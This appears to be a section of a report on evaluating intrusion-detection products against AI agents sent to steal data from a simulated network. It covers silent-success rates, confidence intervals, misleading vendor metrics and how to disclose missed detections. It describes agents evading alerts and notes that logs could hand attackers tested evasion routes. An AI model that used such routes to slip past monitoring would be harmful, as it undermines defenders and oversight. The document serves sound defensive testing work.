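The simulated employees work throughout every run. They open documents, install programs and log in to servers, and administrators use the same remote tools that an intruder might take over. The tester also records ten working days without any agent, when every alert is false. During an attack, it can be hard to tell whether an alert about the employee's laptop is false, because both the employee and the agent are using it.

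A product that flags nearly everything could otherwise look perfect. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested several detectors on attacks against AI agents' own stored data and on the agents' ordinary work:

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STIDE | 55 of 55 (100%) | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| AIDE | 52 of 55 (95%) | 32 of 60 (53%) |
| Falco | 43 of 55 (78%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |

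STIDE flagged every attack, but ordinary work set it off nearly as often, so an alert gave the defender almost no evidence of an attack. The intrusion test therefore counts an alert as a detection only if it concerns something the agent did, which is also MITRE's rule.

### The silent success rate

Suppose the tester completes 20 runs against the default version, and the agent copies the database in 12 of them. In three of those 12, the product raises no analytic detection for any of the agent's actions, even in the 24 hours after the theft. These three runs are silent successes, so the silent success rate is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. The tester needs to keep watching for a fixed time after the theft because some products analyse data overnight.

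With only 20 runs, the true rate could be quite different. Wilson's method, a standard way of calculating a confidence interval for a share, uses this formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.15 and n = 20, the result is 0.206 ± 0.154, or about 5% to 36%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives −1% to 31%, which includes impossible negative rates.

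The calculation treats the runs as independent, so the tester has to restore the network between runs and make sure that one agent can't leave accounts or notes for the next.

Two stricter questions are whether an alert came before the theft and whether that alert was actionable. In four of the nine other successful runs, the first alert came after the theft. In two more, an alert came before it but was not actionable.

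| Result | Runs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reached its goal | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Reached it with no actionable alert | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26% to 66% |
| Reached it with no alert beforehand | 7 of 20 | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| Reached it with no alert at all | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |

A company deciding whether its defences are good enough may care most about the second row, but different testers can measure the last row more consistently because defining "actionable" takes more judgement. Reports should give all four figures together, because an agent that triggers an alert but steals all of a company's data within 20 minutes would not count as a silent success.

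Suppose the tuned version allows one silent success in 20 runs, or 5%. The interval for that rate is 1% to 24%, which overlaps heavily with the default version's, so the tester couldn't claim that tuning had helped. Even zero silent successes in 20 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

More runs would narrow the interval. With 15 silent successes in 100 runs, for example, it would be 9% to 23%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time on Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost about $17,000 and take 1,540 hours, or less than a week if split across ten copies of the network. Labelling the runs by hand would probably cost more than running them.

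### Why "75% of successful intrusions were detected" misleads

The agent succeeded in 12 of the 20 runs, and the product raised an actionable alert in only three of those 12, or 25%. A vendor could truthfully say of the same runs that its product detected 75% of successful intrusions, because it raised an alert in nine of the 12. That figure counts four alerts that came after the theft and leaves out the eight runs in which the agent failed.

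The denominator causes a further problem, because it changes with the attacker's success:

| Situation | Goal reached | Silent successes | "Successful intrusions detected" | Silent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 of 20 | 3 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 15% |
| Weaker model | 4 of 20 | 1 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 5% |
| Stronger model | 20 of 20 | 5 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 25% |
| Original model, better blocking | 6 of 20 | 3 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 15% |

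The vendor scores 75% against each of the first three models, although the strongest gets away unnoticed five times as often as the weakest. In the last row, the vendor has improved its product so that it stops six intrusions it previously only detected. This change makes the company safer but lowers the advertised figure from 75% to 50%.

NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of reporting AI benchmarks can mix up different notions of performance. The 75% combines the model's ability to break in with the product's ability to detect the intrusion. The silent success rate also depends on both, but its denominator is always the number of runs. It describes one model against one defence, and the same model could have a very different rate against another product.

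### The published record

The tester's report starts with a summary that tells readers what they need to interpret the results. For the imaginary test, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and date; cyber safeguards off |
| Harness | Name and version; list of tools; no internet access |
| Budget per run | 100 million tokens or 48 hours |
| Defence | Product and version; default settings; blocking on |
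| Runs | 21 started, 1 excluded after a network fault, 20 counted |
| Goal reached | 12 of 20 |
| Failed runs | 8 of 20: 5 stopped by blocks, 2 out of budget, 1 refusal |
| Silent successes | 3 of 20 (15%; interval 5% to 36%) |
| False alerts | 30 in 10 days without an attack |
| Actions outside the permitted network | 0 in 21 runs |
| Agreement between labellers | 91% of actions |

A failed run has different implications depending on why it failed. A block is evidence about the defence, a run that used up its budget might have succeeded with a larger one, and a refusal shows only that this version of the model declined the task.

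The excluded run also needs an entry. AMTSO considers it unfair to include an unfinished test without clearly marking it, but leaving one out can also change the result. The silent success rate would have been 3 of 21 (14%) if the excluded run had failed, or 4 of 21 (19%) if it had been another silent success. Printing both rates shows that the exclusion doesn't matter much here.

In place of MITRE's scripted sub-steps, the rows of the results table are milestones that an agent has to pass on any likely route. This extract shows the best detection at each milestone for five of the 20 runs, with totals for all of them:

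| Milestone | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Reached | Flagged when reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second account | Telemetry | Technique | Telemetry | Blocked | None | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 |
| Second computer | None | General | Telemetry | – | Telemetry | 16 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Database opened | Telemetry | Telemetry | Telemetry | – | – | 14 of 20 | 3 of 14 |
| Data copied out | Telemetry | Telemetry | Tactic | – | – | 12 of 20 | 5 of 12 |
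| First alert | None | 3 hours before goal | 25 minutes after goal | At the block | None | | |
| Outcome | Silent success | Success, actionable alert | Success, late alert | Failed, blocked | Failed, out of budget | | |

The last two columns have different denominators. The agent copied the data in 12 of 20 runs, and the product flagged the copying in five of those 12. Dividing five by 20 would understate the product's detection rate, because the other eight runs had no copying to flag.

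A data file behind the table lists every action with its time, technique, target and alerts. Outsiders could use it to apply a different time limit for actionable alerts or group the actions differently. Shen and colleagues used MITRE's published data similarly to check vendors' claims.

### Whether to publish what the defence missed

The same file would show attackers which actions drew no alert and expose the vendor whose product missed them. MITRE has published vendors' misses since 2018, but its scripts mostly repeat behaviour that investigators had already described in public. An agent may find a route that nobody has documented, and a log of it succeeding without an alert would give attackers a tested method for evading a known product. MITRE's experience therefore gives only weak support for publishing everything at once.

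Protecting the vendor's reputation is a weaker reason for secrecy, because customers have an interest in knowing what their product misses. AMTSO's rules let a tester include a product even if its vendor asks to be left out. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) confirms that a test of eight vendors' products complied with the current version of the standard, although only two of the vendors chose to participate formally. Participants can check how the tester configured their product and comment on the results. Giving vendors these rights but no veto would be fair in AI intrusion tests too, though a vendor that feels ambushed may be less willing to help with the next one.

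A delay would give the vendor time to close the gaps before attackers read about them. Poireault reported that SE Labs shows vendors the findings of its PIVOT programme before release, partly so that they can find weaknesses. But if legitimate and malicious changes look alike, as in the identity test that MITRE dropped, a vendor might not solve the problem in 90 days or even a year. Delaying everything would also make the results stale, since new models appear every few months.

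Publishing only totals would avoid both problems and still give readers the silent success rate on the first day. But readers couldn't check how the tester had labelled the actions or whether an alert was actionable. Totals can also reveal more than the tester intends when the numbers are small. If a table shows that all three silent successes used the same remote administration tool, attackers learn which tool to try first.

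A third option is to give the full logs only to people with a reason to see them, such as the vendor, a national cybersecurity agency and approved researchers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend something similar for dangerous biological details. The developer would leave them out of the public report but give them to an independent body, which would add a statement to the report. Everyone else then has to trust that body, and whoever controls access can exclude critics.

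Combining these would work better than using any one alone. The vendor and the cybersecurity agency get the logs as soon as the runs end. A few weeks later, the tester publishes the summary and the totals for each milestone, with a statement from an independent body that they match the logs. The action-by-action file follows after 90 days, without the exact commands for any route that still works. Existing standards support the early access and the outside check, but they don't settle the length of the delay, which should depend on how quickly vendors fix such gaps in practice.

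The tester may also want to withhold the product's name during those 90 days, because a high silent success rate could draw attackers to its customers. Publishing the configuration before the first run could reveal the name, so the tester could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the configuration file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, and release the file with the detailed results. Readers could confirm that the tester had fixed the defence in advance, but only after the delay.
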